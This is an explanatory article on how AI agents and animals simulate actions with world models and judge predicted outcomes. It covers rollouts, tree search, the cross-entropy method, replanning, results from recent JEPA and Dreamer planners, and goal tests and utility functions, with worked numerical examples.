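# How agents simulate their actions and judge the predicted outcomes as good or bad

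## What does an agent need in order to test actions before taking them?

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some end. People, crows, companies and warehouse robots are all agents. Many agents only react to what is in front of them, but others think of several things they could do, predict where each would lead, judge the results and act on that judgement. AI researchers call this model-based planning, and psychologists who study much the same ability in rats and people call it goal-directed control. It is useful for AI safety because a machine that can foresee a bad result has a chance to avoid it. Whether it does depends on how well it predicts and on what it counts as bad.

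In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by modelling. He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives and choose the best before acting. Shipbuilders tested the design of the Queen Mary on a model in a tank rather than at full size, and a person can likewise work out whether a bridge will hold without building it and sending a train across. Craik split the process into three steps: translate outside events into symbols, derive further symbols from them, and translate the results back into events. The model need not look like the thing it models. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers, and it worked because it added up oscillations in the way that tides do.

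Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand. According to *Business World Model* (2026), Fikes and Nilsson in 1971 described each action by its preconditions (what has to be true beforehand) and its effects (what becomes true afterwards). This turned planning into a search through the states that a chain of actions could reach. Other programs combined planning with learning from reward. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020), a survey of these systems, traces the combination back to Samuel's checkers program of the 1960s.

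### The loop and its parts

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to the far side of a house. A short route runs close to a vase, and a longer one mostly avoids it. The robot observes where it is and where everything else is. It proposes taking the short route, taking the long route, or staying put. It predicts the outcome of each action, judges those outcomes, and takes the action with the best one. Then it observes again, because the floor may have been slippery and the result may differ from the prediction, and repeats the process.

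A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether the parcel has arrived and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. The results of actions are seldom certain, so each possible next state has a *transition probability*. This is written P(s′|s,a) and is the chance that the world will next be in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. For any one state and action, these chances add up to 1.

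The agent's *world model* predicts how the world will change, given the present state and an action. In the simplest case, it is a table of estimated transition probabilities. Moerland and colleagues describe how to estimate them by counting how often each state followed the action and dividing by the number of times the agent tried it. The *outcome evaluator* judges the predicted states as good or bad. Here it gives each state a score, U(s′), though it can take other forms. The *planner* proposes actions, uses the world model to simulate them, and selects one.

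Researchers differ on what counts as part of the world model. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exclude both the planner and the rewards, and point out that a weather emulator can be a good world model without a planner. Moerland and colleagues count the reward function as technically part of the model. Keeping the parts separate is more useful for understanding failures, because a robot can predict the results of its actions correctly and still misjudge which results are good, or the reverse, and the two faults need different repairs.

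One predicted step is usually too little to judge an action by, so the planner can repeatedly apply the world model to its own predictions. A *rollout* is one simulated course of events produced this way, and the *horizon* is the number of steps it runs. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves the word "trajectory" for a course of events in the real environment. In the modern systems that *World Models* (2026) surveys, the planner typically runs several candidate sequences of actions as rollouts and scores each one with learned predictors of reward.

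A model that predicts well one step at a time may still produce rollouts that are no use for planning. Chu and colleagues set three conditions for a useful rollout. It has to stay usable over its whole horizon instead of degrading as small errors accumulate. It has to change in a stable and sensible way when the action changes. And it has to obey the laws of the setting, so that a parcel does not pass through a wall. A model can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a model might produce smooth, plausible films of a robot crossing a house, but much the same film whichever route the robot takes. That model would be useless for choosing a route.

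Finally, a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, with or without simulation. A planner that starts afresh at every moment counts as a policy, and so does a fixed list of responses. An agent can also simulate long before it acts. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites Sutton and Barto's textbook definition of planning as any use of a model to produce or improve a policy. A robot could therefore simulate its actions overnight and follow the resulting policy all day without simulating anything further.

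### The expected-score rule

With these parts in place, the standard way to choose is to multiply the score of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each action, and take the action with the highest total:

choose the action a that maximises Σ P(s′|s,a) U(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose the robot's world model predicts that on the short route, the robot will deliver the parcel with probability 0.95 and break the vase with probability 0.10. On the long route, it will deliver the parcel with probability 0.80, perhaps because the battery sometimes runs out, and break the vase with probability 0.01. If it waits, it will do neither. Delivery and breakage are independent. The outcome evaluator gives +10 for a delivery and −20 for a broken vase, so a trip in which both happen scores −10.

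| Predicted result | Score | Short route | Long route | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, vase whole | +10 | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0 |
| Delivered, vase broken | −10 | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Not delivered, vase whole | 0 | 0.045 | 0.198 | 1 |
| Not delivered, vase broken | −20 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0 |
| **Expected score** | | **7.5** | **7.8** | **0** |

The robot takes the long route. Because the points add, we can get the same totals more quickly by calculating 0.95 × 10 − 0.10 × 20 = 7.5 for the short route and 0.80 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 7.8 for the long one. The 7.8 is an average over the possible outcomes, and no actual trip scores it. Even on the long route, the robot may fail to deliver or break the vase. The table also assigns probabilities to the results of actions the robot will not take, and it is unclear what those probabilities refer to.

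### Agents that do without simulation

To test actions before taking them, an agent needs more than a representation of the state it wants. A thermostat has some representation of a wanted state, its target temperature, but it only compares that target with the room's current temperature. It does not predict how warm the room would be in an hour if the heating stayed off.

Reflex rules ("if something fragile is near, stop") have the same limitation, but they can still produce impressive work. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) describes an experiment in which Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers, and the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Beavers build excellent dams, but they seem to do it more by following a rule like "cover the noise" than by predicting where the water will go.

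A policy learned by trial and error is a more serious alternative. A second robot with no world model could try both routes and keep a running average of each route's score. Given enough trips, it too would settle on the long route. But the true averages differ by only 0.3 points, while the scores of single trips vary by several. The robot would therefore need roughly 2,700 trips on each route, breaking about 300 vases, before the gap between its averages was two standard errors from zero.

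Dennett based a well-known classification of creatures on this difference. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection among their kind. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions and repeat those that are rewarded, which works as long as no early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures reject the worst options before acting, which, in the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett adds that this selection works only if the creature has an inner environment containing a lot of information about the outer one. The inner environment cannot be a literal replica, because touching a hot stove in it would then cause a real burn.

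In some discussions, Dennett counts as a Popperian creature any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter its actions before it tries them, which includes fish. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that this standard is far too low, because Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell meant food, would meet it. On Godfrey-Smith's account, a Popperian creature needs something inside it that assesses consequences, and it is not clear that any animal besides humans has this, though some mammals and birds are candidates.

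An agent also needs to predict what its own actions would cause, which is harder than learning which events go together. An animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall may learn to look for fruit on windy days without realising that it could shake the branch itself. Godfrey-Smith describes a test of this by Taylor and colleagues, who gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box. The crows repeated actions that had earned them food but, unlike two-year-old children, did not work out that they could produce an effect they had only seen happen.

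Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, has since suggested a halfway stage in which rudimentary Popperian creatures rank their options by an immediate feeling, as if some options smelled bad. He also grants that all the types in the classification are cartoons. One of his examples is a rat that gets sick once and avoids the food ever after. The rat judges the food to be bad but need not predict what eating it would lead to, which is why its judgment is easy to fool. Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard better fits the loop described here, which needs a predicted consequence as well as a judge.

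### What simulation buys and what it costs

The first advantage of a model is that mistakes made in it do no damage. Moerland and colleagues define a model as "reversible access" to the workings of the environment, meaning that the agent can return to the same state and try a different action, as often as it likes and in any order. An agent can't do this when it acts in the real world. The robot can break the vase a thousand times in simulation, whereas a real robot that explores at random can easily wreck itself before it has learned anything. Oh makes the same argument about robots and self-driving cars, because real trials with them are expensive, slow or unsafe.

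This saving is easy to overstate, because the robot needs some way to learn the probabilities. If it can learn the figure of 0.10 only by knocking over vases, it has to knock some over before simulation can help it avoid doing so. Simulation saves most when somebody supplies the model, or when experience from other jobs carries over to this one.

The other large advantage of a model is that it carries over when the rewards change. Suppose the owner replaces the vase with a plastic one, so a breakage now loses 5 points instead of 20. The planning robot recalculates, gets 9.0 for the short route and 7.95 for the long one, and switches to the short route on its next trip. It has nothing to relearn, because the house hasn't changed. The trial-and-error robot has stored two averages, with no record of how much of each came from deliveries and how much from breakages, so it needs many new trips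 to update them. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* describes the same contrast in psychology: when an outcome suddenly loses its value, for example because the subject has eaten its fill, goal-directed behaviour adapts quickly, while habits change only after new experience of reward. In an early machine version from 1997, Atkeson and Santamaria changed the reward in a pendulum-swinging task after 100 trials. Moerland and colleagues report that the system with a model adapted much faster and needed less real data.

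However, planning takes a lot of computation. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* contrasts it with looking up stored values, which is less flexible but takes little computation. With three actions available at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences to consider, even before accounting for chance. In chess, even the best supercomputers cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, according to *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*. More planning also doesn't always improve results. Moerland and colleagues cite two studies in which agents did best with a moderate amount of planning per real step, rather than exhaustive search or no planning.

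The other drawback is that the agent depends on its model, and even a small error can lead it to choose badly. Suppose the delivery robot's world model puts the chance of breakage on the short route at 0.08 when the truth is 0.10. The short route now scores 7.9, so the robot takes it, even though it carries ten times the long route's risk to the vase. Observing again, the last step of the loop, helps somewhat. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes replanning after every few real actions as a common but partial remedy for model error. A robot that has drifted off course can notice and correct itself, but replanning can't save the vase if the first sign of a bad estimate is the crash. Craik wrote in 1943 that any working model is "bound somewhere to break down" because it is an analogy and differs from the thing it imitates.

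## How does an agent predict where its actions lead and search among them?

A robot with three possible actions can predict where each one leads and compare the results, but a robot arm has many more options. In Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) experiments, each action is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere took up to 18 such actions. Each number can take any value in a range, so the agent can't simulate every possible plan. It needs a world model that can predict the results of actions it has never tried, and a search procedure that finds a good plan after simulating only a tiny share of the possible plans.

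### Rules, tables and learned networks

In a hand-written model of preconditions and effects, the rule for putting a cup in a cabinet might require that the robot is holding the cup and that the cabinet is open. Its effect is that the cup is in the cabinet and the hand is empty. If opening the cabinet also requires an empty hand, a planner can work out from the rules alone that the robot must open the cabinet before picking up the cup. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, use a similar example and point out that a step can satisfy these rules even when the arm has no clear path to the shelf. Planners for real robots therefore also check each step against the geometry of the scene.

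A transition table can handle chance, but it grows quickly. Suppose the delivery robot distinguishes 1,000 positions in the house, whether the parcel has arrived, and whether the vase is whole. That makes 4,000 states. With three actions, the table needs 4,000 × 3 × 4,000 = 48 million probabilities, and a second vase would raise this to 192 million. Most of them would be zero, but the robot would still have to try each action in each state many times to fill the table in, because it couldn't use what it learned at one doorway to predict what would happen at another.

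Rules and tables also require the agent to know which state it is in. Often it has only partial or unreliable sensor readings, so it keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. Hu and colleagues give the standard update, in which the agent predicts the new state with the transition model, then weights each possible state by the probability of getting the new reading in that state. Suppose the robot pushes a closed door, which opens 80% of the time. Its sensor reads "open" 90% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is shut. If the sensor now reads "open", the weights are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for open and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for shut, so the probability that the door is open is 0.72 / 0.76, or about 95%.

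A neural network can apply what it learned at one doorway to another. Engineers train it on recordings of what a machine saw, what it did and what it saw next. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes networks that predict observations, such as the next camera image, from networks that predict *latent states*, which are compressed internal descriptions of a situation.

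One advantage of predicted images is that people can spot mistakes in them. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked a human player to attempt 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or building a wall, inside learned models of the video game Minecraft. The player completed five tasks in the larger version of Oasis, which tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built after the player had placed a few blocks. The player completed 14 in their own model, Dreamer 4, which predicts compressed states and then turns them back into images.

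A planner often doesn't need the images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses each camera image from about 150,000 numbers to 192. One network, the *encoder*, compresses the image, and another, the *predictor*, takes those 192 numbers and an action and predicts the next 192. If the networks were trained only to reduce prediction error, the encoder could give every image the same 192 numbers. The predictor would then always be right, but the model would be useless. LeWorldModel prevents this collapse by adding a second training term that pushes the encodings to spread out in a bell curve. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of design that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022.

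Compression loses some detail. Maes and colleagues tried to recover physical facts from the latent states of three such models. They could determine a cube's position accurately, but its rotation was hard to recover from any of the three. An agent can't plan to reach or avoid something that its latent states leave out.

### Building a rollout

In LeWorldModel, building a rollout takes four steps:

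1. Encode the current camera image as a latent state z₁, and an image of the goal as z_g.
2. Give the predictor z₁ and the first action of a candidate plan. It returns a predicted state ẑ₂.
3. Give the predictor ẑ₂ and the second action to get ẑ₃, and continue to the horizon H.
4. Score the plan by the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal, ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². This is the plan's cost, so lower is better.

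A rollout uses no new camera images after the first step. Maes and colleagues use a horizon of five predictions, each covering five small actions, so a rollout spans 25 time steps.

A short horizon leaves out everything that happens later. Suppose the delivery robot simulates four steps, but the parcel's destination is ten steps away. Every rollout ends before the delivery, so every direction scores zero. A *value estimate*, V(s), deals with this by giving each state a guess at the total reward still to come from there. The score of a rollout is then

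r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H V(s_H),

where r₁ to r_H are the predicted rewards at each step and s_H is the last predicted state. The number γ (gamma) is 1 or slightly less, and it makes later rewards count for less. If the robot's value estimate is 7 for the hall and 1 for the cupboard, it heads for the hall, even though it has not simulated the delivery. It can learn these values from experience. Each time it moves, it adjusts the value of the state it left towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached.

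A value estimate gives little weight to distant rewards. Dreamer 4 uses a discount factor γ of 0.997 in Minecraft, which runs at 20 steps per second, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for about 5% of its full amount. Experienced human players need about 24,000 steps to find a diamond, and a reward that far away would count for practically nothing. Dreamer 4 works towards the diamond through a fixed sequence of smaller tasks, each with its own reward.

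### Searching a tree of actions

If there are few actions and the horizon is short, the agent can simulate everything. Exhaustive look-ahead works like this:

1. List every action available in the current state.
2. For each action, predict every possible next state and its probability.
3. Repeat from each of those states until the horizon.
4. Score the states at the horizon, using a value estimate if there is one.
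5. Work backwards. Where chance decides what happens, average the scores by probability. Where the agent decides, keep the action with the best score.
6. Take the best first action.

This finds the best plan under the model, but the tree soon becomes unmanageably large. If each action has two possible results, the 59,049 ten-step sequences counted earlier have about 60 million possible endings.

Monte Carlo tree search builds only part of the tree, and spends most of its simulations on the branches that look promising:

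1. Start at the current state and move down the tree. At each state, choose the action with the highest value of: average score so far + c√(ln N / n). Here N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried this action there, and c sets how much the search explores. Untried actions go first.
2. On reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Estimate how good the new state is, either by playing on at random to the end or with a value estimate.
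4. Update the averages and counts of every action on the path.
5. Repeat until time runs out, then take the action that the search tried most often from the current state.

Suppose the search has visited a state ten times, trying action A six times with an average score of 0.6 and action B four times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, adding the bonus gives A 0.6 + 0.62 = 1.22 and B 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26. The search tries B next, even though A has the better average, because B has had fewer tries and so gets a larger bonus. Each further try of B shrinks that bonus, so the search returns to A if B keeps scoring worse.

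MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, showed that this search could work with a learned model. Its predecessor AlphaZero had searched with the exact rules of chess and Go. MuZero learned its own model from play and matched AlphaZero at both games. It also learned to play Atari games, for which it had no rules to search with. Its model predicted only the latent states, rewards, values and promising moves that the search needed, and did not have to reproduce the board or screen. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, contrast this with JEPA-style planners, whose models learn only to predict the next latent state. Such a model is not tied to one set of rewards, but the planner needs some other measure of success, usually the distance to a goal image.

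### The cross-entropy method

Tree search suits games with a limited list of moves. For an arm whose actions are continuous numbers, many recent planners use the cross-entropy method, which makes random guesses, keeps the best ones and then guesses again near them:

1. Choose a mean and a spread for each number in the plan.
2. Draw a batch of candidate plans at random from bell curves with those means and spreads.
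3. Simulate each plan with the world model and calculate its cost.
4. Keep the plans with the lowest costs, which researchers call the elites.
5. Set the mean and spread to those of the elites, and go back to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, return the final mean as the plan.

Suppose an object starts at position 0 and a robot must push it to position 10. The world model predicts that a push of strength u moves the object to position 2u, so its squared distance from the goal is (2u − 10)². In each round, the search samples four pushes and keeps the two with the smallest squared distance.

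| Round | Pushes tried | Costs | Kept | New mean | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4, 0, 3, 6 | 324, 100, 16, 4 | 3, 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0, 4.2, 5.1, 6.3 | 16, 2.56, 0.04, 6.76 | 4.2, 5.1 | 4.65 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.1, 4.6, 4.9, 5.2 | 3.24, 0.64, 0.04, 0.16 | 4.9, 5.2 | 5.05 | 0.15 |

After three rounds, the search is close to the right answer, 5. The method only runs the model on each guess and doesn't solve an equation, so it works with a neural network whose inner workings nobody can write down as a simple formula.

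With LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues draw 300 plans per round, keep 30 and run up to 30 rounds. Planning takes under a second, even with as many as 9,000 rollouts. Predicting images is much slower. *V-JEPA 2* compares its latent model, V-JEPA 2-AC, with the video-generating model Cosmos on the same graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose one action from 800 simulated candidates, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to simulate 8,000, making it about 150 times faster per candidate.

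The cross-entropy method can still return a bad plan. If some of the elites pass to the left of a vase and others to the right, their average may go straight through it, and the search then depends on later rounds to settle on one side. Maes and colleagues note that the method isn't guaranteed to find the best plan when the cost function has several separate low points. The method also works less well as plans get longer, because there are more numbers to guess. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) lists this problem as a remaining limit of a model that predicts faster and further than the original.

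Terver and colleagues compared the cross-entropy method with other ways of searching and found it the best overall. One alternative repeatedly makes whichever small change would improve the plan fastest. This worked very well on some simulated arm tasks, where the arm could head straight for the goal, but badly in mazes, where it got stuck on plans that every small change seemed to make worse. A newer approach is to train a network to propose good plans directly. *LeFlow* (2026) does this and uses LeWorldModel only to check and rank the proposals, which raised success and cut planning time roughly tenfold on four simulated tasks.

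### Replanning and compounding error

An agent that finds a good plan doesn't have to carry out all of it. In *model predictive control*, it replans as it goes:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Search for the best plan up to the horizon, for example with the cross-entropy method.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Throw away the rest of the plan and go back to step 1.

Suppose the surface in the pushing example is stickier than the robot's model predicts, so a push of strength u moves the object only 1.8u instead of 2u. The robot pushes with strength 5, and the object stops at 9 instead of 10. A plan with only one push would end there, but this robot looks again, sees that 1 unit remains and pushes with strength 0.5, which brings the object to 9.9. The next push brings it to 9.99. Each time the robot looks and pushes again, it removes nine tenths of the remaining error, even though its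 model is still wrong.

Replanning matters more as rollouts get longer, because errors build up. If each predicted step is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of a rollout with no errors is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, for 20 steps and about 36% for 50. An agent that observes its surroundings after every step starts each new prediction from a real observation, so errors in its earlier predictions don't build up in its estimate of its current state.

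In practice, each prediction error affects the ones that follow. An early mistake makes the model's next input slightly wrong, and perhaps unlike anything in its training data, so the next prediction tends to be worse. Terver and colleagues show that such errors can grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, if each step stretches the existing error by 10% and adds 1 mm of new error, the total after 20 steps is about 57 mm, compared with 20 mm without the stretching.

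Engineers can reduce the problem by training the model on its own predictions as well as on real observations, so that it learns to recover from small mistakes. Terver and colleagues found that this helped, but that too much of it made single-step predictions less accurate. Training worked best with two-step rollouts in simulated environments and six-step rollouts on recordings of real robots. *Fast LeWorldModel* avoids feeding some predictions back into the model by predicting each later state directly from the current one and the actions in between. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews these and other kinds of remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

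Even with replanning, the choice of the first action depends on the whole rollout, so if the end of a 20-step plan is badly mispredicted, the agent can start in the wrong direction. A model that is accurate on average can still mislead the planner, because the search may select the very plans whose outcomes the model predicts too favorably. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found this with simulated robot arms.

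### Using simulation for practice

The procedures above simulate before each action. Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, uses simulation to improve a policy instead. It mixes real and simulated experience:

1. Take one action in the real world and see what happens.
2. Use the result to update the stored score for that action in that state.
3. Use the same result to update the world model.
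4. Pick several earlier states and actions from memory, have the world model predict their results, and update the stored scores as if those results had really happened.
5. Repeat.

With 50 simulated updates for each real one, the delivery robot could learn a lot from a few trips. If a trip shows that the hall is now blocked, the simulated updates can adjust the scores of all the rooms that lead to the hall without the robot driving through them again. The robot's policy is then to take the action with the best stored score in each state.

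In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber did something similar with neural networks. As Oh describes it, they first trained one network to compress images, then another to predict the compressed states, and finally a small controller to act inside the resulting simulation. Each part stayed fixed once it was trained, so the first network could not adapt its compression to the task. The later Dreamer systems trained the parts together, in a loop between real and imagined experience. The 2023 version was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It practised in the real game throughout training, for up to 100 million steps.

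Dreamer 4 learned without playing the game. Hafner and colleagues first trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Next, they trained it to imitate the human players and to predict rewards. Finally, they froze the world model and let the policy practise inside it. Each rollout began at a moment from the recordings, and the policy chose the actions from there. Training then made an action more likely if it turned out better than the value estimate, and less likely if worse.

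Hafner and colleagues then tested the policy in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. They also built a policy from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, and trained it only to imitate human players. That policy made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in simulation helped most with the harder items.

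Such a policy acts fast but is less flexible than a planner. Dreamer 4 practised 20 tasks chosen in advance, whereas a planner such as LeWorldModel can take an image of a new goal and search for a way to reach it.

### How well current planners work

Results on simulated tasks vary widely. In Push-T, a common test, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. With the cross-entropy method, the best model of Terver and colleagues succeeded in 70% of Push-T trials and 84% of trials in a maze. After training on recordings of a real robot, it succeeded in only 31% of trials that involved placing objects in a simulated kitchen. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel, with the same search method, reached up to 82% success on moving a two-jointed arm to a target and 68% on moving a cube.

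Newer models do better on some of these tasks. *D-JEPA* (2026), which adapts a world model to choosing between actions, reports 88% on Push-T. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects instead of patches of an image. It completed 86% of 108 robot-arm tasks, against 35% for V-JEPA 2.1. The difference was largest on tasks where the arm had to put an object in a given place, with success rates of 77% and 0%.

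Comparing percentages from different papers is risky because scores depend heavily on the details of the test. For example, DINO-WM, an older planner, scores 66% on Push-T in tests by Terver and colleagues, but 84% in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026).

Real robots are a harder test. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from under 62 hours of robot video, and the researchers tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It planned with the cross-entropy method and replanned after every action. It reached a given position every time, picked up and moved a cup in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. However, the researchers helped by trying several camera positions to find one that worked well and by providing three images for each pick-and-place task: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place.

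In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, V-JEPA 2-AC failed every pick-and-place trial when given only an image of the final goal. This is probably because it measures progress by how closely the predicted scene matches that image. To move a cup, the arm first has to reach for it and lift it, which can temporarily make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that looks only a step or two ahead then rejects these actions in favor of ones that keep the scene closer to the goal image.

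The same paper adds a second planner that works on a longer time scale. Its world model predicts the results of stretches of movement, which lasted up to four seconds in training. This upper planner searches for a few stretches that lead to the goal, then gives the lower planner the first predicted state as a target. The lower planner searches for the small actions that reach it, and both replan at every step. With both planners and a single goal image, the arm succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box.

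The two-level planner also does better when the goal is far away. On Push-T, the ordinary planner's success rate fell from 84% to 17% when the goal was 75 steps away instead of 25. That is far below the roughly 59% (0.84³) we would expect if the longer task were simply three of the shorter ones in a row. The two-level planner succeeded 61% of the time at 75 steps.

| System | Task | How it chooses | Success | Reported by |
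|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Real arm, move a cup, three goal images | Cross-entropy method, replanning | 80% | *V-JEPA 2* |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Real arm, move a cup, one goal image | Cross-entropy method, replanning | 0% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with two levels | Real arm, move a cup, one goal image | Cross-entropy method at both levels, replanning | 70% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
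| Best JEPA model | Simulated Push-T | Cross-entropy method, replanning | 70% | Terver and colleagues |
| LeWorldModel | Simulated two-jointed arm | Cross-entropy method, replanning | up to 82% | *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* |
| Dreamer 4 | Minecraft, iron pickaxe | Policy trained in simulation | 29% | Hafner and colleagues |

A planner with two levels must predict its own behaviour as well as the world's, because the upper level may set a target that the lower level can't reach. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes a planner called RS-JEPA that learns from practice where its lower level ends up. On six tasks with a real arm, it succeeded in 26 of 120 trials before practising and 64 afterwards, compared with 24 for V-JEPA 2-AC. In one task, the arm had to move a cup out of the way before opening a drawer.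 RS-JEPA succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and V-JEPA 2-AC in 3. In another task, which involved inserting a peg, the researchers halved the size of the movements that the arm could make. The physics of the scene had not changed, so a model of the scene alone could not predict that some targets were now out of reach. RS-JEPA learned this in two rounds of practice and inserted the peg in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for a planner that did not model its own behaviour.

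## How can good and bad outcomes be represented?

The delivery robot in the first example gained 10 points for a delivery and lost 20 for a broken vase. Points are only one way to describe what its owner wants. A designer could instead use a yes/no test, a picture of the finished job or a limit on risk, and the robot might then act differently even with the same predictions. As before, the short route has a 0.95 probability of delivering the parcel and a 0.10 probability of breaking the vase. For the long route, these probabilities are 0.80 and 0.01.

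### Goal tests

The simplest outcome evaluator is a *goal test*, which separates successes from everything else:

U(s) = 1 if s is in the goal set G, and 0 otherwise.

The expected score of an action is then its probability of success. If success means only that the parcel has arrived, the vase has no effect on the choice, and the robot takes the short route because 0.95 is higher than 0.80.

A test can also cover a whole course of events. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for such tests, has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so a designer can write "the parcel eventually arrives and the vase is always whole". Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating objectives by the rankings of policies each can produce. A formula in linear temporal logic is either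 true or false of a course of events, so it allows only two ranks. If three robots deliver in two, five and ten minutes, at least two of them must tie.

However, these formulas can express some goals that discounted rewards can't. Suppose the robot works forever and has the same chance of breaking a vase every day. If that chance is above zero, however small, the robot will almost certainly break one eventually. The probability that no vase ever breaks therefore drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the daily chance rises above zero. Subramani and colleagues show that a sum of discounted rewards can't represent this jump, because it changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly.

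### Distance to a target

A goal test gives the planner no guidance until some rollout succeeds. A distance to the target lets it tell a near miss from a far one. Guttenberg, Yu and Kanai (2017), in *Counterfactual Control for Free from Generative Models*, trained a network to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. Their planner then looked for actions that would make this sum small:

1.2|x − x₀| + 1.8v² + 3.0(θ − θ₀)² + 0.8ω²

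Here x is the cart's position, v its speed, θ the pole's angle and ω how fast the pole is turning, while x₀ and θ₀ are the targets. The speed terms matter because a pole can be upright for an instant while falling fast. The researchers later made the target position x₀ swing back and forth without retraining the network. The agent almost always kept the pole up for at least 500 steps and could follow the target if the swings were slow enough.

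Somebody had to choose the four weights in that formula. When the goal is an image, the encoder sets the weights implicitly instead. A picture of the parcel on the right table also shows the chairs and the light from the window, and nothing in it indicates that a broken vase is worse than a moved chair.

The distance between latent states can also be a poor measure of how far an agent still has to go. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, tested LeWorldModel on a simple task in which a dot has to move through a doorway into another room. The dot reached the goal in 91% of trials when it was 25 steps away, but only 27% when it was 75 steps away. In the failures they examined, the dot got stuck far from the goal. The researchers also calculated the latent distance to one goal from every position in the two rooms. Within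 12 pixels of the goal, latent distance ranked positions almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the real path length. Over the whole map, the correlation was −0.17.

The latent states still contained the dot's position, so the fault was in how the planner measured distance. You and colleagues linked latent states from the training data to their close neighbours and measured the shortest path along the links, like measuring distance by road instead of in a straight line. Success at 75 steps rose to about 95%. The path measure also did better than straight-line distance when they replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so bad predictions could not be the whole explanation.

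*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes the same problem in other navigation tasks, where the closest match to the goal image may be a similar-looking spot on the wrong side of a wall. Going round through the doorway often makes the match worse before it gets better, as with the arm that had to lift a cup. Better prediction may not help. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, in its runs, choosing the world model with the lowest prediction error worked against the property that planning depended on.

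### Utility functions and the case for them

A *utility function* gives every outcome a number, so it can rank any number of outcomes and also say how much better one is than another. The outcome can be a state, as in U(s), or a whole history h, in which case the agent maximises

Σ P(h|plan) U(h), summed over all histories h.

When two paths end in the same state, only a utility over histories can rate them differently. For example, one robot might break a vase and replace it with an identical one, while another never touches the vase. A sum of rewards over the steps of a rollout is a special case of a utility over histories.

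The main argument for using such numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning gambles over a finite set of outcomes, and it has these conditions:

- **Ordering:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, and if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is better than B, and some other mix is worse than B.
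- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then "A with probability p, otherwise C" is better than "B with probability p, otherwise C".

The agent's ranking meets these conditions if and only if some utility function gives the better lottery a higher expected score every time.

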